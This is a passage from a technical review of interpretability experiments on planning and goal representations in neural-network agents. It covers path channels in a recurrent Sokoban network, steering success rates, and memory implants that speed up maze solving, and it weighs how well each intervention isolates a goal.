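The results also depended on the layer, but did not match the probes' accuracy. Probes decoded box pushes best in layer 2, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for pushes up, down and left. In the corridor levels, changing the planned push in layer 2 worked no better than adding random directions, while changing the agent's own planned step there worked well. In layer 3, changing the push worked better than changing the step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts in layer 2 or just after it.

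These experiments altered the plan and left the goal alone. The agent pushed the boxes onto the same targets, but by another route.

### From probes to path channels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had also found a plan in a network of this kind. The plan predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They noticed that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before committing to a course of action.

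Later work explains much of how the network makes and uses the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of such a network and found that 59 of them hold routes. Most of these "path channels" stand for one direction, and high activity at a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in that direction. The construction of a route has several parts:

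- The network first marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
- Its weights then extend each route, typically by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases its last few steps.
- Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.
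- Other channels pick out the next move from the finished route and pass it to the output.

The researchers tested parts of this account by altering the network's activity and weights. When they made the activity at certain walls positive, the network planned a route straight through a wall. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. Like the fruit fly work, this study traces a signal from the target to the movement, and it does so through the weights.

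It also shows why the agent prefers short routes, which a probe could easily miss. A short route connects its box and target first and then suppresses competing routes, but the path channels don't encode how long a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An agent can therefore behave as though it were minimising a quantity without comparing values of that quantity anywhere.

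To measure how much the network depends on the path channels, researchers erased what those channels carried over from the previous step and let the network rebuild them from its latest observation. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The 37 other channels include those that mark the targets, but the agent can see the targets again at every step, so the small drop doesn't show that it hardly needs to know where they are. The test measures how much the network depends on memory, which matters more for a plan because a plan takes time to build.

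Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, using 10,000 moves.

| Activity changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for the agent | 20.7% |
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |

They conclude that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The difference is large for the agent's own movements but within the margins of error for boxes, so the box probes seem to have found directions that work nearly as well as the channels. The agent's path channels score only 53.2 per cent because they determine the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

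Bush and colleagues found much higher rates for the agent's path, but this does not contradict the 20.7 per cent. They changed several squares at every step and looked at the whole route, while Taufeeque and colleagues required the next action to change. The two groups also trained their networks separately.

The highest score in the table is the least informative about goals, because channels that encode only the next action will control that action almost perfectly whatever the agent's goal is.

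### Implanting the memory of a solved maze

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must remember where things are. In the main task, the agent sees only the 3 by 3 squares around it in a 10 by 10 maze. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and tries again. It typically explores for about 250 steps before settling into an efficient route, which it then repeats.

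The researchers took the memory of an agent that had already settled and implanted it at the start of a new run. The typical time to settle fell to about 50 steps. They then looked for the part of the memory responsible using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions that correlate as strongly as possible. Here, one direction in each pair was in the agent's memory and the other was in a description of the shape of its route. They ranked the memory directions by correlation strength and replaced some with noise before implanting the memory.

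| Memory at the start of the run | Typical time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete memory of a solved run | About 50 steps |
| Leading directions kept, the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| Leading directions randomised, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

The last two rows act as controls for each other. If noise in the memory were harmful in itself, randomising the lower-ranked directions should have slowed the agent down too. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports an earlier test on a similar agent. Disturbing that agent's most informative directions doubled the length of its paths and halved its success rate, but many kinds of damage could do that. The experiment in the table is more convincing because damage is much less likely to make an agent solve a maze five times as fast.

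However, the implant does not isolate the goal's location. The saved memory comes from a run that had solved the task, so it may also contain the positions of the walls, the route, the next few moves, or just a signal that exploration is over. Selecting the leading directions doesn't narrow this down much, because Li and colleagues chose them for their correlation with the shape of the whole route, which depends on the start, the goal and every detour between them. An agent given only the goal's location would still have to find a way around the walls, and might take between 50 and 250 steps to settle.

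Two changes to the experiment would separate these possibilities. The researchers could implant a memory from a maze with the same walls but a different goal, and see whether the agent first goes to the goal from that maze. They could also block the remembered route just after implanting the memory. An agent that has stored the goal's location should look for another way to the same square, while one that has stored only a sequence of moves should get stuck or start exploring from scratch.

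### Specific changes and large effects

The interventions with the largest effects were generally not the ones that said most about a goal.

| Change | What the change specifies | How far behaviour followed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese channels in the maze network | A location | Partly | How much of the signal is in other channels |
| Planned routes in Sokoban | A route to a fixed target | Mostly, depending on the layer | How much comes from disturbing the short route |
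| Next-action channels in Sokoban | One move | Almost completely | Nothing about the goal |
| Memory of a solved maze | Possibly the whole task | Almost as far as a complete memory allows | Whether the goal, the walls or the route matters |

This pattern is expected because replacing most of a network's state, or a signal close to its output, is bound to change behaviour, as in the patching of GPT-OSS-20B. A modest effect from changing only a location can therefore be better evidence about a goal than a success rate near 100 per cent from changing an action or an entire memory. How specific an effect is also has to be judged from the controls. Mini and colleagues included swaps between mazes with the same cheese location, but Li and colleagues included no comparable test for the walls or the route with their implants.

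Of these studies, only the maze network study compared the effect of editing the goal signal with the effect of moving the cheese itself to the same squares. The comparison showed that the 11 channels, at least as the researchers edited them, do not account for all of the agent's cheese-seeking. An equivalent test in Sokoban would move a target in the channels that mark targets, then move it on the board, and check whether the agent builds the same plan both times.
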